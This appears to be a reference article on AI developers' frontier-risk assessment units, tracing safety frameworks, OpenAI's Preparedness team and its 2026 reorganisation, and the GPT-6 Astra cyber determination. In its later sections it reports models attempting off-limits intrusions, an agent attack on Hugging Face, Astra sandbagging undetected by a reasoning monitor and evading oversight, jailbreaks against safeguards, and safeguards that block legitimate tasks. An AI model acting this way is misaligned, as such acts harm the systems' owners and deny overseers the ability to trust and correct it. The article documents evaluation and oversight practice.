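# Preparedness and frontier-risk assessment units at AI developers

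## What a frontier-risk assessment unit does

A frontier-risk assessment unit is the staff at an AI company who assess whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe and whether the company's precautions are strong enough to justify launching it. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The staff may form a named team or be spread across several departments. They follow a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which protections the company must have if a model has certain dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such policies. The dangers they most commonly cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research. METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of frontier models, played a large part in starting the practice of writing these policies.

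### Why the frameworks appeared in 2023

In 2023, developers wanted rules for models that did not exist yet. Anthropic (2026) recalled that language models were then essentially chat interfaces, and that it needed a way to handle risks that were absent when it wrote its rules but could emerge quickly. It made a conditional promise to apply stricter protections if a model turned out to have a certain dangerous ability. A company can make such a promise without first determining whether or when the ability will emerge.

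Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. A week later METR, which then went by the name ARC Evals and had been consulting with several parties on the idea, set out the general pattern in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A responsible scaling policy, on METR's definition, specifies what level of ability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go on until those protections improve. METR wanted five things in it:

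- Limits: which observations about a model would indicate that continuing is unsafe.
- Protections: which present measures the company needs in order to contain the risk.
- Evaluation: how the company will catch early warning signs promptly.
- Response: whether the company is prepared to pause if abilities pass the limits and protections cannot catch up quickly.
- Accountability: how others can verify that the company keeps its promises, and how it may change them.

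METR pitched these policies to people who disagreed about the size of the danger. Someone who wanted a moratorium and someone who thought the worry premature could both accept a rule to stop when tests show danger and carry on when they don't. METR stressed that this depends on the tests being accurate. It also said that a developer might in some scenarios carry on despite the danger, if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary promises to fall short, and a month after publication it amended the page because readers worried that it was offering these policies as a good substitute for regulation.

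At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing safety frameworks, which only a few had previously chosen to do. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai among the signatories. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish its framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and would proceed only if it judged that the risk remaining after protections were in place was below them. In the extreme case, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

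The clause that matters most for assessment units commits the companies to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work. It does not require a dedicated team. The companies also set their own thresholds and judge whether a model has crossed them, although the UK government announced that 27 nations had agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies have only partly followed through. Ten of the original sixteen signatories appear on METR's December 2025 list of companies with published policies. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai do not. Laws in California and the European Union have since made parts of the practice mandatory.

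### One model through the cycle

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron and is assessing whether it could help someone with biological weapons. Heron and its results are invented. The steps mostly follow the policy version that Anthropic adopted in October 2024 and replaced in February 2026.

Before any testing, the unit develops a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, how they would do it, and where they would get stuck without help. Heron's assessors choose a small group with some undergraduate biology that wants to produce a known pathogen. They reason that such a group could find plenty of written information but would fail in the lab because it lacks skills that specialists acquire through practice. The assessors therefore need to find out whether Heron can make up for the missing skill.

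For this worry, the capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger protection. Anthropic's 2024 threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use such weapons. Measuring help requires a baseline, and OpenAI's framework, as METR excerpts it, uses the tools available in 2021, so that a new model doesn't look harmless merely because last year's was nearly as useful. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) urges companies to agree on thresholds while they design the tests rather than debate them during the evaluation. That seems right, if only because a launch date has usually been set by the time results come in and could influence the debate.

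Evaluators cannot test the threshold directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that they cannot watch an amateur build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on the process. Heron's unit uses three indirect tests: written questions for the model, multi-step tasks that the model carries out with software tools, and an uplift trial, in which some volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory procedure with Heron and others attempt it without. Heron outscores specialists on the written questions. In the trial, 11 of 20 volunteers succeed with Heron and 8 of 20 succeed without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

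All of this requires elicitation, which means drawing out the most the model can do. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on questions it may be able to answer, so the testers use a version of Heron without its refusal training. They also train it further on the tasks, write expert prompts and give it tools, because a real attacker might trick the public version into answering (a "jailbreak") or steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw. With better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several.

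Because a unit cannot test continuously, it aims for a safety buffer by setting its warning level below the real threshold, which leaves room for capabilities to grow between rounds of testing. Anthropic's 2024 rule required a full new assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements. OpenAI (2023), in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, set the trigger at a twofold rise. Both rules depend on weaker warning signs appearing before the dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart object that the two could appear together, and the frameworks do not rule this out.

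The unit then writes a capability report, which sets out the results, argues for a conclusion and recommends what to do. The report is the basis for the determination, the recorded finding on whether Heron has reached the threshold. In this case, the finding is that it cannot be ruled out.

The safeguards now have to be good enough. METR's 2023 proposal used this same danger as its example and set two conditions: users must be unable to get the model's help with a weapon, and thieves must be unable to steal the weights. Under the proposal, a developer that cannot prevent such misuse should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models of that kind until its security improves. Heron's developer trains the model to refuse, adds filters that screen questions and answers, restricts access to the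 weights, and pays skilled people to try to break through these protections.

A second report argues that these measures are enough and describes the risk that remains. A real example is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the model Claude Opus 4. Specialists call a structured argument like this, with evidence behind each step, a safety case. Someone senior reads both reports and decides whether to launch Heron, and perhaps on what terms, such as releasing its full biology skills only to vetted laboratories.

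After launch, the unit watches for signs that the argument has failed. Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to state in advance what evidence would show that the system was still within the accepted range of risk, and then to look for that evidence, for example in the jailbreaks people report for a reward. Better scaffolding can invalidate the first report, and a new jailbreak can invalidate the second.

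### Present, ruled out, or neither

The wording of Heron's determination carries a lot of weight, because a unit can reach three different findings and companies act differently on each.

Showing that a model has an ability requires the simplest reasoning, because a model that completes a task can do it. Barnett and Thiergart call such a result a lower bound on what the model can do. However, the bound applies to the test task, which only stands in for the dangerous one. Heron's high marks on written questions show that it knows the material, but concluding that a novice could use that knowledge to make a weapon requires a further inference.

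To rule out an ability, the unit must argue that the model lacks it, which is occasionally trivial. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early text model that plainly cannot process audio, given its architecture and training data. Nobody can rule out Heron's abilities in biology that way, so the unit must argue from tests that Heron failed, and it may have failed them only because the testers did not try the right thing. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities.

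For weapons misuse, that conclusion is stronger than a unit needs to worry about, and they largely grant this. The unit needs to know how much help attackers could extract, so it would have its answer if it could reliably elicit more from the model than any plausible attacker could. They think current testing falls well short of that. Anthropic's 2024 standard similarly held that researchers with resources scaled to those of realistic attackers should fail to get sufficiently useful results. So "ruled out" in a determination means that certain people could not reach the capability with foreseeable techniques before the next round of tests. This reasoning does not work for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, because such a model might use abilities that no tester had found or do badly on the tests on purpose.

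Heron is the remaining case, in which the unit can neither show the ability nor rule it out. Anthropic said in February 2026 that real models were in this position, which it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic wrote this in a post defending a rewrite of its own commitments, which gave it some reason to stress the ambiguity, but the problem still looks genuine. It differs from the one Barnett and Thiergart feared, in which low scores conceal an ability, because Anthropic's models scored high and might still lack the ability.

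When test results are inconclusive, the choice of safeguards depends on the developer's framework. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, if the company could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards while stating that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The same model with the same test results could have launched under the old safeguards if the framework had required proof of danger first. Stronger safeguards at launch therefore do not prove that anyone found the model dangerous.

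### Who measures, writes, advises and decides

Phrases like "the company found the model safe" combine four separate jobs. The first is measuring, which means running the tests, and the people who do it may work in the unit, elsewhere in the company or outside it. The second is writing the finding, which takes judgement because two competent people could describe Heron's 11 against 8 differently. The third is advising, which means reviewing the finding and recommending a course of action. The fourth is deciding, which means accepting the residual risk on the company's behalf.

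Companies divide these jobs differently. In 2023, OpenAI gave the testing and the reports to a Preparedness team and created a Safety Advisory Group to advise the leadership and the board. In its later framework, as METR quotes it, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination of what the tests showed and also decided whether to deploy. Giving both decisions to the same people makes responsibility clear, but it also means that people with commercial reasons to launch determine what the tests showed.

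### Neighbouring work

Alignment researchers try to make a model inclined to do what its developer intends, while an assessment unit judges the model as it is. A unit that reports that a model is dangerous and that nobody knows how to fix it has done its job. METR said that a scaling policy does not replace alignment research or security work, and that it commits the developer to succeed at both if it wants to keep scaling. The two fields overlap because some frameworks now list misalignment among the dangers to track.

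Assessment units deal with harms that are rare and enormous, while everyday misuse teams enforce rules against things like scams and spam across many users. The safeguards Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 were aimed at extended, start-to-finish help with weapons of mass destruction, not at single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. Not every company limits its framework to such harms. METR notes that the framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers malware and child sexual exploitation. Everyday enforcement also supplies evidence to the assessment unit, and OpenAI's 2023 framework listed observed misuse among the sources for updating its risk ratings.

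## OpenAI's Preparedness team from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023, and the team's name has since become a common label for this kind of work. The announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, named Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the team. The team would track four dangers: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. It would also write and maintain the company's safety framework. The framework's working title was the Risk-Informed Development Policy, which OpenAI had changed to the Preparedness Framework by December.

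OpenAI already had two safety teams, and Madry explained how Preparedness differed from them in a talk that December, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023). Safety Systems dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's products, and Superalignment dealt with bad AIs harming people. Preparedness covered the remaining risks, which he described as "bad people doing bad things with AI". The team studied how the harm such people could do would change as models improved, and what could contain it.

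The division was never strict, because Madry's list included from the start a model copying itself off the company's servers, which is a danger from the AI itself. Still, OpenAI described the split in much the same way to the UK government before the country's AI safety summit that autumn. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to aligning superintelligence, and presented Preparedness as its answer to the misuse of increasingly capable models.

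A colleague's recruiting post, *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, described the team as the main one for evaluations, forecasting and risk assessment for catastrophic risk. Madry wanted it to work like a scientific group. In his *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), given to a Senate forum on 6 December, he said the aim was to move discussion of catastrophe from hypothetical scenarios to measurements and predictions based on data. At the talk, he said that the team had to be especially confident when it reported that a risk was not real yet, and that the field had little science to rely on.

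The team also ran a public competition to find dangers that nobody had listed. It offered $25,000 in credits for OpenAI's services for each of the ten best entries and received hundreds of submissions. Winning entries covered tampering with patients' medicine doses and plane crashes caused by radio-frequency interference. Roughly 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, which was already one of the four categories.

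### Who did what under the 2023 framework

OpenAI published a beta version of the framework on 18 December 2023. Under it, a finding about Heron, the invented model from the previous section, would have passed between the Preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company's leadership and the board.

The Preparedness team would have run the biology tests and entered the result on a scorecard, with grades from low to critical. A model was graded "high" if it gave anyone with basic training in a relevant field meaningful help towards a weapon. If the team thought Heron deserved that grade, it would have made the case in the monthly report that OpenAI required for the SAG, the leadership and the board together. The team could also ask for an urgent review if a severe risk developed quickly.

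The SAG, whose members came from across the company, would then weigh the evidence. Its chair would send the case, with draft next steps and reasons, to the leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) for a decision, and copy in the board and the Preparedness team. If the grade stood, OpenAI could not release Heron until safeguards had brought the remaining risk down to medium. The board could reverse the decision, and the company had to send it the relevant documents without being asked.

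Neither the team nor the SAG had a veto. OpenAI stated that its leadership could make decisions without the SAG, so the group could not "filibuster". The leadership also appointed the SAG's chair and members in consultation with the board, and expected both to rotate, with the members changing yearly. The SAG was meant to recommend measures that were as targeted and undisruptive as safety allowed, with a pause as the last resort. It was also meant to call safety drills, ideally at least once a year. OpenAI wanted these drills to rehearse how it would withstand pressure from its own business and culture.

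The team's influence came from its direct access to the board and from producing the evidence that everyone else relied on. A chief executive who disagreed with the team could still overrule it, and then only the board could reverse the decision.

An audience member at Madry's talk raised a different worry, that a panel consisting only of OpenAI employees would share the outlook of people who choose to work there. Madry agreed that groupthink was a danger, but said the SAG existed to guide internal decisions and would get outside views in other ways, including from independent auditors. He added that its members would come from product and research as well as the safety teams. This widened the group's expertise and also let people responsible for launches help shape its advice.

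### The heads of the team

The leadership changed often enough that a table helps.

| Period | In charge of Preparedness |
| --- | --- |
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry |
| July 2024 to late March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, at first with Lilian Weng |
| Late March 2025 to February 2026 | No publicly named head |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro |
| By August 2026 | Leads for separate risk areas, reporting to Saachi Jain |

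OpenAI moved Madry to another job in July 2024, nine months after announcing the team. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the company had told staff he would take a "bigger role within the research organization" and work on reasoning. She thought the new job looked much less prominent than the old one. NDTV reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly that Madry was working on a very important research project and that Candela and Weng would take over the team in the meantime. Less than a week after the move, according to NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, a group of Democratic senators sent Altman a letter about safety at the company. The letter came after the move, so it could not have caused it, and the reports describe no other link between the two.

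Weng, who headed Safety Systems, left OpenAI that November. Candela's departure from the role is harder to date. In an interview for OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), recorded that July, he spoke of "wrapping up my stint on preparedness" at the end of 2024. A copied CV, Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, lists him as head until April 2025. The best evidence is his own post from mid-April 2025, quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, in which he wrote that he had become an intern on a healthcare team three weeks earlier.

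These accounts are consistent if he began winding down in late 2024, changed jobs in late March 2025 and announced the move in April. The CV also dates the start of his time as head to March 2024, four months before Altman announced it. March appears to be when he joined the company, since he told his interviewer that he had first worked on a small project in Safety Systems. After about three months as an intern, he became OpenAI's head of recruiting.

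OpenAI reorganised its preparedness work around the time Candela left. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group" (SAG), chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and had spread preparedness work across several teams that handled capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Agarwal had led the SAG for about two months by then. The spokesperson said she was in effect running all the governance work, including judging which safeguards were necessary. OpenAI published the second version of its framework, which Candela had been closely involved in writing, on the same day as Obsolete's article. The new version did not name the SAG's members.

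According to OpenAI, the work was already distributed sixteen months before the argument over whether the company had broken up the team.

OpenAI began looking for a single head of preparedness again in December 2025. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, reported advertised pay of $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman warned that the job would be stressful. He wrote that OpenAI already had a strong foundation for measuring capabilities and now needed a more nuanced understanding of how people could abuse them. The new head would develop threat models, run evaluations, set thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Rogelberg named Madry as the previous head and did not mention Candela, an understandable mistake given that OpenAI had barely publicized either change.

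OpenAI hired its new head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, its closest rival, and he held the post for less than six months. Noqta's *OpenAI Hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* (3 February 2026) describes his previous job as safety work at Anthropic on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* also reported the appointment.

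### The reorganisation of July 2026

The first change was in the management above the team. On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving. He had been head of safety systems since 2024, and his job had included the preparedness evaluations. Stan (2026) summarised the report the next day in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became Vice President of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent one.

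*OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Jackson Chen, 2026) described Heidecke's role as passing to an executive in charge of both research and safety. Stan's fuller account indicates that OpenAI kept the post of head of safety systems and placed Glaese above it. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

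In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and handed areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated this and added that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Scandinaro was staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

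An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. ETV Bharat received the same statement (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). TNW added the denial to its article on 18 August, admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

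The two sides disagree about whether the team still exists, but they agree that senior people now lead separate risk areas. OpenAI said these people report to Jain. Its statement called her head of safety, without the "interim" used in July.

Part of the dispute may be about what counts as a team. Specialists who all work under Jain could fairly call themselves one. Someone who thinks a Preparedness team needs its own head, and one group that compares the evidence on every danger, could fairly say it has gone, since Scandinaro has moved and OpenAI named no successor in its statement. It would help to settle the matter to know whether anyone below Jain still has the job of combining the findings from every area into one assessment, as the team did in its monthly reports. OpenAI did not say in its statement, nor did it name the three leads. Scandinaro's new subject makes him an obvious candidate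 to lead the work on self-improvement, but OpenAI did not say that he does.

Madry, who had left OpenAI in May 2026, announced his return on 19 October, writing that AI had since entered "a different regime" of progress, according to La Nación's *“Prioridad central”: un exjefe de Seguridad de OpenAI vuelve a la compañía* (2026). He apparently did not return to his old post, but would work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reported that Pachocki wanted his help with the pace and implications of AI progress and what they should mean for OpenAI's strategy. That sounds more like advising the company's leaders than running tests. In November OpenAI announced embedded assessors from four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* it set out its protections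 at each stage, from research through internal use to public release.

### One team or separate leads

The best reason to keep assessors together is that the dangers overlap. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its risk categories were likely to interact. A model that can find and exploit security flaws unaided is a cyber risk, and it could use the same skill to escape the company's servers, which the 2023 framework classed as an autonomy risk. A cyber lead and a self-improvement lead might each report a tolerable result, even though someone who read both reports would be alarmed. TNW had this in mind when it wrote that no single team now held the whole picture.

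A central team can also take responsibility for dangers that nobody has been assigned. The 2023 framework gave Preparedness the job of looking for such dangers and arguing for their inclusion. Leads with fixed subjects have less reason to do this. Persuasion is an example of an area that might be overlooked. It was one of the original four areas and the most common concern among the competition's entrants, but OpenAI's August 2026 statement listed no lead for it. Another group may be handling it, but outsiders would know whom to ask if a single team were responsible.

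TNW makes that last point more strongly, saying that under the old structure "a named team owned that call", so regulators, reporters and staff could point to the team afterwards. This overstates the team's authority, because under the 2023 rules it was responsible for the evidence while the chief executive made the decision.

The first argument for separate leads is that each category needs different expertise. Someone who can judge a virology experiment may be unable to judge an attack on a computer network, and in 2023 OpenAI gave the use of specialists as one reason for having separate categories. TNW adds that warnings sent to a central function can be filed without anyone acting on them, because the people who write the assessments are not the people closest to the models. Assessors who sit beside the engineers see problems earlier and can get them fixed. TNW notes that many security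 organisations have spread their staff out for this reason and considered it an improvement.

Natalie Cone, who runs OpenAI's public forum and interviewed Candela in 2025, said the Preparedness team was "always swamped" and that its work was on the critical path to product releases. If one small group has to test every model before launch, any delay looks like its fault, and the easiest way to shorten the delay is to test less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions were not very fair and that the company's practices remained rigorous. Separate leads could divide the work, although they would face the same launch dates.

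The leads' independence depends a good deal on whom they report to. TNW places them inside the teams that ship the product, and if that is right, they would be assessing their own managers' work. OpenAI says they report to the head of safety, which would be less of a problem and close to having a central team with three sections. But if the July memo still holds, Jain reports to Glaese, who also oversees research, and a reunited Preparedness team would come under Glaese too. The merger of safety with research therefore probably matters more for independence than the reported break-up of the team.

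OpenAI's history is a poor argument for a central team. Between October 2023 and July 2026, the Preparedness team had no publicly named head for about ten of the thirty-three months, and no head lasted a full year. Outsiders also didn't get the clarity that TNW values, since they learned of Madry's removal from a leak and of Candela's exit from his own post. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person with a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". One anonymous remark can't settle whether the team's authority depended on Madry's personal standing, but it fits the 2023 rules, under which the team could persuade but not block. If its authority did depend on him, the team lost it when he moved.

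Separate, named teams are also easy to close. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. TNW counts Preparedness as the third such closure, but OpenAI disputes this. By both accounts, the Preparedness team was still in place when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

David Robinson, who had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve frontier launches, resigned from OpenAI and published his reasons in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* identifies him as a Safety Transparency Lead. He objected to the company's sprint from one launch to the next and its habit of strengthening safeguards after problems emerge, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. A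 spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. If Robinson is right, moving the assessors to other parts of the company would change little, because they would still face the same launch schedule.

The record on distributed assessment is shorter and mixed. OpenAI spread the work across teams in early 2025, then advertised for a single head later that year. That suggests it wanted someone in charge again, though Altman's stated reason was that models had become more capable, and both explanations could be true. In early August 2026, days after OpenAI reportedly broke up the central team and distributed the work a second time, it slowed development of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's cyber abilities. TNW takes this as a sign that something inside the company could still stop a launch. The slowdown is fair evidence that the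 leads, or whoever advised the leadership, could still raise an alarm. But if the Financial Times is right, the leads had belonged to a central team until a week or two earlier, so the episode can't show how separate leads would perform after the old team's habits had faded.

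## How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at Critical, the higher of the two danger levels in its safety framework. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that level for cyberattacks. It confirmed the finding on 1 September and began releasing the model on 3 September, with tight limits on its cyber abilities. OpenAI judged the model under the second version of the framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025.

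### The procedure in version 2

Version 2 covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI took persuasion off the list and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. That probably explains why there was no persuasion lead in August 2026.

OpenAI also dropped the low and medium grades, which had played no part in its decisions. A model is now High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

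In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It can reach Critical in either of two ways:

- It finds zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers don't know about, and builds working exploits for them. It has to manage this at all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
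- It devises and carries out a new strategy for a complete attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

The line between High and Critical is less clear than this suggests. OpenAI's earlier post *Strengthening cyber resilience* counted a model as High if it could develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems. On that reading, one zero-day in a strong target doesn't make a model Critical, because the rating depends on how many such targets it can break and whether it needs a person's help.

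An assessment starts with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that indicates the model may have reached a danger level. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which can find that the model has reached that level, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing, a laboratory study or an outside assessment. Version 2 calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the scores alone do not determine the finding.

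If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG reviews the safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or a narrower release.

Appendix B of the framework mostly keeps the 2023 arrangement for making decisions. The SAG makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership can approve them, reject them or act without them. The leadership still appoints the SAG's members and chair, but Appendix B no longer requires it to consult the board first. The chair makes any final decisions the SAG needs, so if the members are split, the chair alone can settle the group's advice.

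The board can still reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Appendix B gives no role to a Preparedness team, so the team's reported break-up shortly before the Astra finding did not change the formal procedure, though it may have affected the quality of the evidence.

### "We cannot rule out"

OpenAI first publicly indicated its concern about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. The night before, it had concluded from expert assessments and the previous few days' internal tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

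"Cannot rule out" is not one of the three findings the SAG can make under version 2. The closest is a request for a deep dive. OpenAI did continue testing, but it did not disclose what the SAG had found at that point. It also acted before it had a firm answer, which version 2 provides for. OpenAI must start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and it must add extra protection during development if it forecasts that a model will reach Critical.

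OpenAI announced isolated test environments, tighter network access, stronger encryption of Astra's weights and monitoring of all the model's work as an agent. It paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI gave its firm conclusion on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and published fuller evidence two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

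Automated tests were of limited use at this level. OpenAI had retired two tests it used for the High threshold because they had become too easy for recent models. In one replacement, ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and tries to turn each one into an attack. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra's training data included old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw OpenAI had supplied, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

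OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control of the software far more often than Sol did, and found and used two zero-days during the test. Another new test, Sandbox Bench, measures whether a model can break components resembling those in OpenAI's own systems. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one.

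The evidence closest to the framework's definition came from trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, then only supervised it for safety and checked its results. They could not offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Using up to 64 subordinate agents, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra adapted its attack to that release in another 12 hours. In a separate trial on a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

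Results from Irregular, an outside security lab, fit the definition less clearly. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-days affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the lab's "Elite" tier.

The definition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described only two in any detail, so the case for Critical is fair but not overwhelming. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, which favours the higher level when the evidence is close. It published an indicative threshold for every biology test but for none of the cyber tests, so the determination was largely a matter of judgement, as version 2 allows. The determination is more credible because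 it went against OpenAI's commercial interest, but OpenAI could have used the same discretion to reach the opposite finding on the same scores.

In biology, OpenAI compared Astra's test results with preset levels. Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for High, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. It fell short on all four current tests for Critical. In AI research, OpenAI found that Astra did not reach High.

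These lower findings assume that Astra was not underperforming on purpose. To check how well it could detect that, OpenAI told Astra to answer badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch Astra reliably if the model tried this covertly. The problem doesn't affect the Critical finding in cybersecurity, because a model can't fake a working exploit.

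### The safeguards and the decision to release

OpenAI built its protections around two dangers: an attacker using Astra, and Astra taking a harmful action that nobody had authorised.

OpenAI defended against attackers by training the model to refuse, screening requests and answers, and applying stricter limits to accounts that looked risky. In a test built from attacks designed to beat earlier models, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Four private firms searched for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own testers, who could see the model's reasoning and the internal safety rules, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added countermeasures.

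OpenAI's first safeguard against unauthorised action was training Astra to stay within its instructions. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time, while Astra never tried. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra controls what its reasoning reveals better than Sol did, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which had limited time for testing, also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring.

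Restricting access removes some of the burden from both layers. The standard release refuses advanced cyber tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI at first reserved such work for a small group of testers and planned to extend access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Standard Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's exploit-writing tasks, compared with 92% for the Daybreak Blue version. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

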